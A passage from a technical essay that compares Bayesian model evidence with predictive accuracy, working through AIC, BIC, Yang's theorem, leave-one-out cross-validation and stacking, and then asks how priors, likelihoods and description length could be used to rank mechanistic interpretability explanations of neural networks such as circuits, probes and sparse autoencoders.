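If many researchers fitted the same model to separate data sets, bias is how far off their average prediction would be, and variance is how much their predictions would differ from one another. The noise is the same for both models. The true model has no bias, while the smaller one is biased because x₁ cannot fully replace x₂. But the smaller model has one fewer coefficient to estimate, so its predictions vary less.

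To compare the two effects, average the error over new outcomes at the n sets of predictor values in the data. With least squares, each estimated coefficient then adds exactly σ²/n to the average variance, however small the coefficient's true value. Dropping q predictors therefore saves qσ²/n. The cost is whatever part of their contribution the remaining predictors cannot reproduce. Multiplying both sides by n gives an inequality that Shmueli credits to Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007). The smaller model has the lower expected error when

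qσ² > β₂ᵀ X₂ᵀ (I − H₁) X₂ β₂

Here β₂ is the list of true coefficients of the q omitted predictors, and X₂ is the table of their values, with a row for each case and a column for each predictor. The superscript T swaps rows and columns. H₁ is the matrix that turns any list of n numbers into its best approximation by the remaining predictors, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. Multiplying X₂β₂ by I − H₁ therefore gives the part of the omitted predictors' contribution that the remaining predictors miss, and the right-hand side is the sum of the squares of that part over all the cases.

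With one omitted predictor, scaled to an average square of 1 and with correlation ρ to the one that remains, the inequality becomes

|β₂| < σ / √(n(1 − ρ²))

The right-hand side is the standard error of the least-squares estimate of β₂, so leaving out a real cause improves prediction when its effect is smaller than the typical error in estimating it. Shmueli's conditions follow from the formula: noisy data, small true effects, highly correlated predictors, and few cases or an omitted predictor that hardly varies.

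The gain from dropping one predictor is usually slight. With σ = 1, β₂ = 0.2, ρ = 0.9 and 100 cases, the true model has an expected squared error of 1.0200 and the wrong one 1.0176. With 132 or more cases, the true model predicts better. Dropping many weak causes makes a larger difference. At 100 cases, dropping 40 causes, each with a coefficient of 0.05 and uncorrelated with everything else, reduces variance by 0.40 and adds only 0.10 in squared bias.

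*Model Selection Techniques* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2018) reports the same result in simulated time series. Each value depended on the previous ten, and the fitted models used between one and fifteen. The true length of ten predicted best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations, but not with 100 or 500.

The true model predicts worse partly because least squares does not shrink its estimates toward zero. In the two-predictor example, multiplying the estimate of β₂ by 0.43 and refitting β₁ lowers the expected error to 1.0143, below that of both models. The best multiplier depends on the unknown true β₂, but a prior scaled to effects of about the right size shrinks the estimate by about that much. As with the nine-frequency model, the true structure predicted badly because of how it was combined with limited data, and a better prior would have fixed the problem.

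### AIC and BIC

Two common formulas for choosing a statistical model differ in how heavily they penalise extra parameters. Let ℓ be the natural logarithm of the highest probability density (or probability) that a model can give the data, d its number of parameters and n the number of cases. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are

AIC = −2ℓ + 2d

BIC = −2ℓ + d log n

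and the model with the lowest value wins. AIC estimates how well a model will predict new data, and 2d corrects for the average effect of overfitting. BIC approximates −2 times the log evidence when n is large. Its penalty is the heavier of the two from eight cases upwards. According to Ding and colleagues, leave-one-out cross-validation behaves like AIC in large samples, while ratios of model evidence behave like BIC.

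For the 58 successes in 100 trials, AIC is 138.1 for the free rate and 138.6 for the fixed rate, so it selects the free rate, which is the better predictor. BIC is 140.7 for the free rate and 138.6 for the fixed rate, which corresponds to odds of 2.8 to 1 for the fixed rate, compared with 2.25 to 1 from the exact evidence.

A regression example shows why AIC and BIC disagree. Let t be the estimate of a coefficient divided by its standard error. If the noise variance is known, adding the predictor lowers −2ℓ by t². Adding it therefore lowers AIC when t² exceeds 2, and lowers BIC when t² exceeds log n, which is 4.6 for 100 cases and 6.9 for 1,000. Estimation error raises t² by 1 on average, so AIC's threshold of 2 corresponds to a true effect of one standard error, the size above which including the predictor improves predictions.

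At 100 cases, BIC tends to exclude real effects of between one and about two standard errors, although including them would improve prediction. These are rank reversals of the kind already seen. For effects below one standard error, both criteria usually favour the smaller model, which is false but predicts better. Shmueli's example is therefore a conflict between truth and prediction in which the posterior need not favour the true model. It would do so if the researcher had a strong prior for the larger model, perhaps based on an established theory that x₂ matters. The more probable model would then be true and still predict worse.

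### Yang's theorem

The statistician Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that, in one important sense, no rule for regression can combine the strengths of AIC and BIC by both finding the true model in the long run and predicting as well as possible at every sample size.

Yang showed that a consistent selection rule cannot be minimax-rate optimal. A rule is consistent here if its probability of picking the true model approaches 1 as the sample size grows. A rule's worst-case error at a given sample size is its highest expected prediction error over the possible true coefficients. The rule is minimax-rate optimal if this error shrinks as fast, up to a constant factor, as the lowest worst-case error that any method can achieve.

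Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, work through the argument with a single predictor x, where the choice is between y = ε and y = βx + ε. Always including x adds σ²/n to the prediction error beyond the noise, whatever β is. A consistent rule must almost never include x when β is zero, so its threshold for the t-statistic must rise without limit as n grows, as BIC's threshold of √(log n) does. If the true effect, in standard errors, is half the threshold, the rule will usually leave x out. The resulting error, in units of σ²/n, is a quarter of the threshold squared, so it also grows without limit.

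The growth is slow. With a million cases, BIC's threshold is 3.7 standard errors, and BIC leaves out x about 97 per cent of the time when x's effect is half that size. Its expected error above the noise is then about 3.5 times that of always including x. AIC's threshold stays at √2 standard errors, so its worst case remains within a constant factor of the best possible. However, AIC includes a useless predictor about 16 per cent of the time, even with unlimited data. The theorem also applies to averaging over models with fixed prior probabilities.

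Casella and Consonni call the cases behind the theorem "extreme, even pathological". The true effect has to shrink as the data grow, always staying just below the threshold at which the rule would detect it. If it were slightly above the threshold, the rule would detect it almost every time. This is a fair objection to applying the theorem to an effect of fixed size, since any such effect eventually exceeds the threshold as the data grow. But a researcher has only one data set, and at any given sample size some real effects are too small for a consistent rule to detect yet large enough to improve predictions.

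For a fixed truth, the two aims are compatible. Ding and colleagues describe the Bridge criterion, which considers only models no larger than the one AIC picks. It replaces BIC's penalty with n^(2/3) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d), which penalizes the first few parameters heavily and later ones much less. The switch distribution, designed for the catch-up phenomenon, has a similar aim. Ding and colleagues tested the criteria on time series of 500 observations. They measured efficiency by dividing the lowest error above the noise among the candidates by the chosen model's error above the noise, so 1 is perfect.

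| True source of the data | AIC | BIC | Bridge criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on 3 previous values | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Depends on 10 previous values | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Not among the candidates | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

BIC did much better when the true model was simple, and AIC when the true model was complicated or not among the candidates. The second row matters most here because BIC picked models that used about four previous values on average, even though the true model was a candidate.

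*Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) extends the conflict to mixture models, which describe a population as several overlapping groups. It compares one bell curve with a mixture of two and measures error by the squared Hellinger distance, which is half the total squared difference between the square roots of two probability densities. The best possible worst-case error falls in proportion to 1/n, and a rule like AIC with a large enough constant achieves this rate. With a penalty like BIC's, the worst-case error is larger by a factor that grows at least as fast as log n.

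They also state that every consistent rule has this drawback, but this part is less useful because it requires the chance of missing the second group to vanish at the same pace for all two-group populations. No rule can meet this requirement and also recognise single groups, because the two groups can be arbitrarily close together.

Their simulations show the trade-off. With 100 observations from a particular two-group population, AIC found the right number of groups in 63 per cent of runs and BIC in 49.5 per cent. When BIC was wrong, it had mostly selected only one group. With 10,000 observations, BIC was right every time, while AIC still added a third group in 11.5 per cent of runs.

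### When every candidate is false

A set of hypotheses is misspecified when none of them is exactly true. The posterior then cannot find the truth, but with enough data it generally concentrates on the candidate closest to it, as Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) note in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and a hypothesis q, this is

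D(p, q) = sum, over all outcomes x, of p(x) × log₂(p(x)/q(x))

It is the average number of bits per case that someone loses by predicting with q instead of p. So even when every candidate is false, the one that the posterior settles on in the long run also has the best expected log score, once each candidate's parameters are at their best values. This agreement holds only for log scores and for new cases from the same source, and it does not show that the closest candidate resembles the truth in any other way.

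When two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, more data tends to concentrate the posterior on one of them, even though neither predicts better. Suppose that each trial succeeds with probability 0.5, and the only two hypotheses are that the rate is 0.4 and that it is 0.6. Both have an expected log score of 1.029 bits per trial, against 1 bit for the truth. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The log odds therefore go up and down at random, and tend to move further from zero as the trials accumulate. One hypothesis or the other has a posterior probability above 99 per cent in 27 per cent of batches of 100 trials, 73 per cent of batches of 1,000 and 91 per cent of batches of 10,000. The Occam factor plays no part, because neither hypothesis has a parameter to learn.

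Oelrich and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same random-walk behaviour more generally, and they show that published research has a similar problem. One case is a well-known model of the economy by Smets and Wouters, with a basic version and eight variants. One variant had a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times to imitate collecting new data. In 35 per cent of the resampled data sets, one version had a probability above 0.99, but it was one of five different versions depending on the data set. In their other case, a brain-imaging study put the probability that sound enters a network of three brain regions through one particular region at 1.00. Some resamples of the 25 subjects conclusively supported a different region.

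They also work out when this will happen in linear regression. Let B be the ratio of the evidence for two models that assume the same noise variance σ², while the true noise variance is s². The variance of log B between data sets is

Var(log B) = (s²/σ²) × ‖m₁ − m₂‖²/σ² + ½ × (s²/σ²)² × ‖H₁ − H₂‖²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two models' closest approximations to the true average outcomes, and the double bars with a superscript 2 mean a sum of squares. H₁ and H₂ are now the matrices that turn the data into each model's fitted values, so the last factor measures the flexibility that the models do not share. Overconfidence is likely when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, are flexible in different ways, or underestimate the noise.

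Suppose that two equally good models have the same number of parameters, describe the noise correctly, and make predictions that differ by about half of σ in each of 400 cases. The first term of the variance is then 100. If the models share most of their flexibility, log B has an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 10, so odds of 22,000 to 1 in either direction are unremarkable. The variance does not depend directly on how wrong the models are. But two models close to the truth must also be close to each other, while very wrong models can differ more and so can produce more false confidence.

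### Leave-one-out and a simple truth

Cross-validation has the opposite weakness, because it can fail to strongly favour a candidate that is exactly right, even with unlimited data. In a 2018 paper on the limitations of leave-one-out cross-validation, Gronau and Wagenmakers give an example in which every trial is a success. They compare the hypothesis that the success rate is exactly 1 with one that leaves the rate free. After 100 successes, with a uniform prior on the free rate, the evidence favours the exact hypothesis by 101 to 1. Under leave-one-out, the free-rate hypothesis gives each held-out success a probability of 100/101. Multiplying these 100 probabilities produces odds of only 2.70 to 1 for the exact hypothesis, and more data never raises the odds above 2.72 to 1. That limit depends on the prior for the free rate.

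Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) replied in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* that the example assumes the true model is on the list, which is almost never the case. They also see little harm in the result. As the data accumulate, the rate estimated under the free-rate hypothesis approaches 1, and the two candidates' predictions converge. Reporting the free-rate hypothesis with an estimate near 1 would give a reader much the same information as reporting the exact rule.

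They also object to turning leave-one-out scores into weights as if the scores were evidence. They recommend stacking, which averages the candidates' predictions using the weights that give the average the best leave-one-out score. In the all-successes example, stacking gives the exact rule a weight of 1 at any sample size. It also avoids the false confidence of the previous example. With 5,060 successes in 10,000 trials, the posterior odds for a rate of 0.6 over 0.4 are about 10²¹ to 1. Stacking gives the two hypotheses weights of 0.53 and 0.47, so it predicts a rate of 0.506.

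Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that leave-one-out assumes the observed cases represent future ones, which fails when rare events are missing from the data. If the true success rate were 0.999, a batch of 100 trials would contain no failure about 90 per cent of the time. Stacking would then put all its weight on the exact rule, which gives the first failure a probability of zero. Cases linked in time or space also need special treatment.

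Leave-one-out scores are noisy too, so the method is poor at separating candidates that predict almost equally well, and it gets worse as the number of such candidates grows. For instance, the free rate's advantage of 0.028 bits per case over the fixed rate would take about 260 new cases to reach two standard errors. When there is no clear winner, Vehtari and colleagues recommend averaging the candidates instead of choosing one, or building a larger model that contains them, with priors that limit its complexity.

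Porta Mana (2019), in *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores*, defends the evidence using essentially the same identity as Fong and Holmes. Fong and Holmes saw predictions based on few cases as a source of distortion, but Porta Mana argues that a hypothesis should account for small collections of data as well as large ones. That standard is reasonable for judging a hypothesis together with its prior, but not for predicting the next case.

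Much of this dispute is about the purpose of choosing a model. Vehtari and colleagues suspect that Gronau and Wagenmakers want to be able to conclude that two things are not associated, and predictive scores are badly suited to showing that.

### When better prediction means better explanation

Predictive accuracy may still be a good guide to the truth in general. Scholz and Bürkner (2022), in *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation*, simulated 28,800 data sets of 100 cases each, so they knew the true effect of a treatment x on an outcome y in every one. They fitted 60 models to each data set and checked whether those with better leave-one-out scores also estimated the effect more accurately.

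The models differed in which other variables they included. To estimate the effect without systematic error, a model had to include a common cause of x and y and leave out a common effect of the two. Scholz and Bürkner call models that meet both conditions causally unbiased. They compared only models that included the same variables, so the models in each comparison differed in the assumed shape of the noise and in how the variables combined to produce the outcome.

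Among causally unbiased models, those that predicted better tended to give better estimates. This held in 95 to 99 per cent of data sets for outcomes with only a lower limit, depending on the type of data, and in 63 to 94 per cent for outcomes with both a lower and an upper limit, partly because some estimates were already too good to improve much. Among causally biased models the figures were mostly lower, at 59 to 79 per cent for outcomes with only a lower limit and 51 to 93 per cent for outcomes with both. When the true effect was zero, biased models that predicted better were often more likely to report an effect, and in some settings nearly all biased models reported one regardless of how well they predicted.

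The design doesn't compare different causal structures, which is often the comparison researchers care about most. Scholz and Bürkner acknowledge that predictive performance can favor the wrong structure in such cases. Del Giudice (2024) likewise warns in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* that a variable can improve a predictive model but seriously distort an explanatory one.

Suppose that x and y are independent, each with variance 1, and that z is their sum plus noise of variance 1. Predicting y from x alone gives an expected squared error of 1. Adding z changes the best prediction to ½z − ½x and halves the error. But the coefficient of −½ on x suggests that raising x by one unit would lower y by half a unit, when it would actually have no effect on y. Collecting more data would not help, because the model with z would still have lower held-out error and its estimated coefficient on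 x would converge to −½.

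## Giving an explanation of a network a prior and a likelihood

A regression or a Markov chain assigns a probability to every possible data set, but a mechanistic explanation only identifies parts of a network and the steps they carry out. To apply Bayes' rule to it, we have to add a prior and a likelihood (the probability of the data given the explanation). Two papers from 2025 propose ways to do this.

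### Two proposals

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the outline. Its data, Tₙ, are n questions about a network together with the traces that bear on them, meaning recorded activations and outputs, some of them taken during interventions. For an explanation e,

π(e | Tₙ) ∝ P(Tₙ | e) × π(e)

where π(e) is the prior and ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior can favour sparse or modular explanations, or carry over results from related studies. If the questions cannot separate some of the explanations, the posterior stays spread over them, and researchers can choose the next questions to narrow it as fast as possible. The paper leaves the form of P(Tₙ | e) open.

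Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, are more specific. They start from an awkward case in which two teams studied the same task and published explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework collects properties that philosophers of science treat as signs of a true explanation, and attaches a formula to most of them. Let x_T be the data that researchers fitted the explanation E to, and x_I data that arrive later. The main formulas are these:

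- **Accuracy** is P(x_T | E).
- **The prior** is P(E | background theory).
- **Simplicity** can mean the number of entities in E, its description length in bits, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. Lower is better for all of them.
- **Hard-to-varyness** belongs to any E at a local maximum of log P(x_T | E) − k(E), where k is a measure of complexity. No small edit to such an explanation would raise this quantity.
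- **Fruitfulness** is P(x_I | E).

The posterior is proportional to accuracy times the prior. The later data x_I are not in that product, so two explanations with the same accuracy and the same prior are equally probable even if one would fail on the next hundred prompts. Accuracy can still be a good guide to fruitfulness. If nobody adjusted the explanation to fit the data, and the new cases come from the same source, its average log score on the old cases estimates its average on the new ones. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow x_I to come from a different source, including observations that someone sought out to refute the explanation, and accuracy on the old cases is then a much weaker guide.

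The formula for fruitfulness, P(x_I | E), needs to be changed when the explanation contains an unknown quantity. After 20 confirming prompts, a rule with an unknown departure rate gives the expected answer on the next prompt a probability of 21/22, but P(x_I | E) is 1/2 because it doesn't condition on those 20 prompts. Predictive accuracy corresponds to P(x_I | x_T, E), the probability of the new data after learning from the old.

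An explanation that anyone can patch to absorb a contrary result explains very little. But hard-to-varyness is not a separate safeguard against such explanations if k is the description length and each extra bit halves the prior. With logarithms to base 2, log P(x_T | E) − k(E) is then the log of the posterior plus a constant, so a hard-to-vary explanation is just a local peak of the posterior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that patching a good explanation should reduce its success on new data, but their formula contains only the old data.

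They rank simplicity, hard-to-varyness and fruitfulness as the most important virtues for deciding between explanations, and do not recommend choosing by posterior probability alone. They also call compact proofs promising because the method takes many of the virtues into account. A compact proof turns an explanation into a guaranteed lower bound on a network's accuracy. They note that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger networks.

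### Why the likelihood needs an error model

A trained network computes the same activations and logits every time it receives the same input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accordingly treats a network as a causal model in which each internal value is an exact function of its causes and only the choice of inputs is random. An explanation that makes definite predictions, like the two rules about Mary and John, therefore gives the whole data set a probability of zero if it makes a single wrong prediction. If every candidate has made at least one, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. The only explanation certain to avoid a probability of zero is a full record of the network's own computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation, and it is perfectly accurate but does not compress the computation at all.

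Researchers therefore have to add an error model. The simplest assumes that the explanation is wrong with probability ε on each prompt, independently of the others. The network itself is deterministic, so ε measures how often factors the explanation leaves out change the output on the kind of prompts the researchers chose.

*More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) uses an error model of this kind to summarise a network's yes-or-no answers:

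P(yes) ≈ (1 − γ) × (total weight of the hypotheses that predict yes) + γ × ½

Each hypothesis is a rule without exceptions, the weights add up to 1, and γ is the share of answers treated as coin tosses. With a single hypothesis, ε would be γ/2. The weights come from fitting the formula to the network's outputs in a way that favours few hypotheses, so they are not posterior probabilities, although they resemble them. The rules describe only the network's inputs and outputs, not its internal parts.

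Independence is a doubtful assumption, because an explanation's errors tend to have a pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested circuits on the two-names task and found that they reproduced nearly all of GPT-2 small's right answers but fewer than half of its wrong ones. An error model with a single rate gives every prompt the same chance of error, so it can't represent this pattern.

Researchers also have to decide how to spread ε, the probability of a miss, over the outcomes the explanation didn't predict. If the network chooses between two names, all of ε goes to the other name. If the data are GPT-2's next tokens, spreading ε evenly over the roughly 50,000 other tokens lowers the log probability of each miss by about 15.6 bits compared with the two-name case. For an activation, the natural choice is a bell curve around the predicted value. The width of the curve then replaces ε, and doubling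 it divides the difference in log probability between two explanations by four.

A circuit can be given a likelihood without a separate error model. With everything outside it ablated, it still computes a probability for every token, so researchers could sample tokens from the full network and calculate the probability the circuit assigns to them. But the strength of the evidence would then depend on how many tokens they sample. A thousand samples from one prompt would give roughly a thousand times as much evidence as one sample, without testing the circuit on any new input.

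*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) starts from minimum description length, a principle under which the best hypothesis minimises the length of its own description plus the length of the data's description given the hypothesis. For an explanation of a network, the second part is the length of the corrections needed to make the explanation match the network. Gauderis and colleagues argue that researchers can keep the two parts separate because they have the network itself and no measurement noise. They set a tolerance for error and look for the shortest explanation within it. This removes the need for ε, but someone still has to choose the tolerance.

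### Ninety-five hits against ninety

An example shows how much the error model can matter. Let A and B now be any two explanations that predict one of two answers on each prompt. On 100 prompts, A is right 95 times and B 90 times. B's description is 15 bits shorter, so under a prior that halves with each additional bit, B starts out 32,768 (2¹⁵) times as probable as A.

With the same error rate ε for both, A's five extra hits favour it by

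5 × log₂((1 − ε)/ε) bits

At ε = 0.05 this comes to 21.2 bits, which outweighs the 15 bits for B. At ε = 0.3 it comes to 6.1 bits, so B is preferred.

| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.3 | ε unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data favour A by | 21.2 bits | 6.1 bits | 17.8 bits |
| Prior favours B by | 15 bits | 15 bits | 15 bits |
| Posterior odds | 76 to 1 for A | 470 to 1 for B | 7 to 1 for A |
| A's expected log score on a new prompt | 0.29 bits | 0.58 bits | 0.29 bits |
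| B's expected log score on a new prompt | 0.50 bits | 0.64 bits | 0.47 bits |

The last two rows assume that the hit rates of 95 and 90 per cent persist on new prompts. A then predicts better whatever the error rate, so the middle column shows a rank reversal. All three columns use the same two explanations, the same data and the same prior.

ε sets how many bits of description one extra correct prediction is worth, which is 4.2 bits at ε = 0.05 and 1.2 bits at ε = 0.3. The ranking changes at ε = 1/9, where a correct prediction is worth exactly 3 bits. An error rate of 0.3 was a poor choice because it implies about 30 wrong predictions in 100, and the explanations made 5 and 10. The last column shows the result of treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally probable, separately for each explanation, which avoids having to choose ε. A comes out slightly ahead.

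A reversal is still possible with a sensible error rate, however. B's 15-bit advantage is fixed, while each prompt adds 0.21 bits in A's favour at ε = 0.05. A overtakes B after about 71 prompts, so a researcher who stopped at 60 would have chosen B. At ε = 0.3, A overtakes B after about 245 prompts.

The tolerance that Gauderis and colleagues propose has a similar effect. If a researcher accepts up to 8 misses in 100, only A qualifies. If the limit is 12, both qualify and the researcher chooses B because it is shorter.

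The assumption that the hit rates persist is also somewhat doubtful. Only the prompts on which A and B disagree can distinguish them. If A's five misses are all among B's ten, A was right on all five disagreements, which would happen about 3 per cent of the time if the two were equally good. If the misses don't overlap, the likelihood ratio is the same, but A was right on ten of the fifteen disagreements. Equally good explanations would give A at least that large a lead about 15 per cent of the time.

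### How long is a circuit?

The 15 bits depend on the language of the description. Suppose that A and B are circuits in GPT-2 small, that B has 26 attention heads, and that A has the same 26 and two more. The network has 144 heads in all. Here are three reasonable ways to write down a circuit:

- List the heads one by one. Each costs log₂ 144, or 7.2 bits, so B is 14.3 bits shorter.
- State the number of heads, and then which of the possible sets of that size it is. B is now about 4.2 bits shorter, leaving aside the cost of stating the number.
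- Write yes or no for each of the 144 heads. Every circuit takes 144 bits, and B has no advantage at all.

With ε = 0.3, the data would favor A by 6.1 bits, which is too little to outweigh the prior under the first language but enough under the other two. The choice of language therefore determines which circuit is more probable, even though the network and the circuits' predictions stay the same.

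Measuring description length by the shortest computer program does not remove the difficulty. An explanation's shortest programs in two programming languages differ in length by at most a constant that is the same for every explanation, but that constant is the length of a translator between the languages and can easily exceed 15 bits. Description length also depends on vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure it relative to a background theory, so an explanation becomes shorter once researchers have a name for some mechanism it uses.

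Gauderis and colleagues accept that part of this is subjective. They split the length of an explanation into two terms. The first is the number of bits needed to describe the network's parts and wiring, which anyone can compute once they have fixed a code. The second is the number of bits needed to relate those parts to human concepts, which depends on the reader. A decomposition that shortens the first term can lengthen the second by more. They prove that compression always improves the total if the code gives shorter descriptions to parts that people find easier to understand, but researchers would have to establish separately that a code meets this condition.

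An ambitious recent attempt to find short descriptions has the same gap. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces called subcomponents, training the split so that only a few matter on any one input. They distinguish between finding short descriptions of the activations, of the weights in use, and of the computation. Their method pursues the second goal as a stand-in for the third, and they say that the field has no principled general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. They also group subcomponents into larger components by description length, using a setting α to balance the number of components against their complexity, but they did not tune α carefully.

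An example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows what a strong preference for short explanations could do. Given "The princess lost", the network predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. They found six subcomponents that gave "her" a probability of 0.895 with the others switched off. The same six also produced "her" after "The lady lost". A second search, under a stricter test, kept 150 subcomponents. About 10,000 are in use across the network, so naming one takes around 13 bits, and describing the larger set takes some 1,900 more bits than describing the six. If the only data were the network's answers on such prompts, the posterior would overwhelmingly favour the six.

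In the stricter test, a search program looks for the most damaging way to switch off, fully or partly, the subcomponents that an explanation treats as irrelevant. Under this test, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 for the explanation with six subcomponents and to 0.443 for the one with 150. Nobody computed a posterior in this case, and the figure of 1,900 bits is only a rough count. But in this real network, the shorter explanation reproduces the behaviour and then fails under new interventions. Whether the posterior would favour the shorter explanation depends on whether the data include those interventions.

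### When a hundred prompts are really twenty

A likelihood that multiplies one factor per prompt counts every prompt as new evidence. But researchers usually build prompts from templates, as Wang and colleagues did when they made 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, and changing "Mary" to "Anna" may test nothing new.

Suppose that the 100 prompts in the A and B example came from 20 templates with five pairs of names each, and that whether an explanation holds depends only on the template. Then A failed on one template and B on two. If we count templates instead of prompts, the data favour A by 4.2 bits at ε = 0.05 instead of 21.2, which is too little to overcome B's higher prior, so B wins. Adding two trivial variants of each original prompt would have the opposite effect. It would triple the evidence for A, from 6.1 bits to 18.3 at ε = 0.3, and A would win there instead of B.

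In practice, prompts from one template partly duplicate one another. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can substantially change the circuit a search finds, so rewording makes some difference. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of prompts per template and r is the correlation between them. With m = 5 and r = 0.5, the 100 prompts count as about 33 independent ones, and the evidence for A at ε = 0.05 shrinks to roughly 7 bits. Estimating r requires several templates, and the result applies only to the templates that were written.

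Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework could make this worse. One of the explanatory virtues it lists, co-explanation, is the log of the joint probability of the data minus the sum of the log probabilities of the separate cases. It is zero for a rule with a fixed error rate and independent errors. For a rule with an unknown departure rate and 20 confirming prompts, it is 15.6 bits, because each prompt alone has a probability of 1/2 while all 20 together have a probability of 1/21. An explanation scores higher on co-explanation when it links its cases, but near-duplicate prompts are alike for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

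These are sampling problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes a circuit search as estimating each component's average importance over all relevant inputs from a finite set of prompts, and notes that researchers seldom report how uncertain the estimate is.

### Scores for probes and autoencoders

Researchers have used evidence and description length for longer with probes, which avoid most of these difficulties because they already output probabilities. They turned to these measures because accuracy is a weak test, since a probe can score almost as well on a network with random weights, or on meaningless labels, as on a trained network with real labels.

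Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. Their online code sends the labels in blocks. The sender encodes the first block without a probe, both sides train the same probe on it, the sender uses that probe to encode the second block, and so on. With K possible labels and t₁ cases in the first block, the total is

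L = t₁ log₂ K − sum, over later blocks, of log₂ P(labels in the block | activations, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

This is the running total of predictions that makes up the model evidence, except that it uses blocks. Their other method, the variational code, explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and it gave similar results.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with labels for parts of speech such as noun and verb. As a control, they gave each distinct word a random label, which a probe can only memorise. On the activations of the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on new sentences for the random labels (96.3 per cent) than for the real ones (93.7 per cent). But the variational code needed 267 kilobits to transmit the random labels and only 163 for the real ones. This shows a use for counting early predictions,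 although it is not a rank reversal, since the two probes predict different labels. Voita and Titov wanted to know how easily a probe can extract a property as well as how accurate it eventually becomes, and slow learning is relevant to how easily it does so.

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, compared hypotheses directly by their Bayesian evidence. Each hypothesis paired a set of activations with a type of probe, and the evidence averaged over the probe's possible outputs. Across 28 tasks, activations from a random network never had higher evidence than those from a trained one. On some grammatical tasks, fastText, which gives a word the same numbers in every context, had higher evidence than the language model BERT.

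For each set of activations, Immer and colleagues picked the probe design and the strength of its prior by maximising the evidence. Lotfi and colleagues later showed that this kind of tuning can overfit, and they disputed the results on network architectures obtained with the same approximation. The comparison with random networks is reassuring, but it only rules out one obvious mistake.

Neither score measures the probability of a mechanistic explanation. The labels come from linguists, not the network's behaviour, so even a very good score does not show whether the network uses the property.

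For sparse autoencoders, *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde and Pearce, 2024) proposed replacing sparsity, the number of features active at once, with description length. Training only for sparsity and accurate reconstruction favours ever larger lists of ever more specific features. Description length discourages this because naming each active feature takes more bits when the list is longer, with 14.6 bits needed for a list of 24,576 and 20 for a list of a million. On images of handwritten digits, the best features by this measure were line segments, rather than whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. The data here are activations, so the score measures how compactly the features describe them, and a compact description can still miss what affects the output.

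Later work has mostly developed description length rather than the posterior. Bushnaq and colleagues and Gauderis and colleagues both seek to minimise it. Voita and Titov had interpreted the extra length of the online code, compared with the code length obtained using a probe trained on all the data, as the length needed to describe the probe itself. *Does Compression Imply Generalization* (2026) supports this interpretation by proving that the excess is an upper bound on a suitably defined description length of the trained parameters. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) applies the same kind of code to fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network, where the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much the network has learned.

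### The missing comparison

No study appears to have computed a posterior over rival mechanistic explanations and compared its ranking with how well they predict held-out data. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) comes closest to a posterior over circuits. Parekh took a graph of influences between features for a single prompt, pruned it under up to 25 combinations of thresholds, and recorded how often each connection survived. The connections that survived every time formed a consensus circuit.

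Parekh patched the consensus circuit's activations from one prompt into another. This moved the output 57 per cent as far towards the first prompt's answer as patching every feature that survived at least one pruning. Patching the same number of random features moved it 20 per cent as far. Parekh compares the survival frequencies to posterior probabilities but says clearly that they are not posterior probabilities. They measure how robust a connection is to the analyst's choice of thresholds, and a different set of thresholds would give different frequencies.

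Other recent work on comparing explanations does not use posteriors. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides error bounds that stay valid when researchers scan many candidate circuits and decide when to stop as they go. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *From Circuit Evidence to Mechanistic Theory*, use a program that learns logical rules to determine when two circuits are instances of the same mechanism. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) suggests Bayesian methods for inferring the connections between components as one direction for future research.

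In November 2026, Hu and colleagues wrote that a general logic for getting from interpretability results to mechanistic claims "remains missing". They propose a set of principles that does not use probabilities. Under one principle, researchers state what operation a component performs, then derive which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. A Bayesian would need these predictions to write down a likelihood, but researchers can also test them on new interventions without computing a posterior.

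## Whether the statistical divergence carries over to networks

Since nobody seems to have compared the two rankings for explanations of a real network, the case that they can diverge rests on an argument from statistics. It has five premises:

1. Explanations of networks have fitted parts.
2. Researchers have too little data to determine those parts well.
3. The data are noisy.
4. None of the candidates is exactly true.
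5. Later cases resemble the ones used for fitting.

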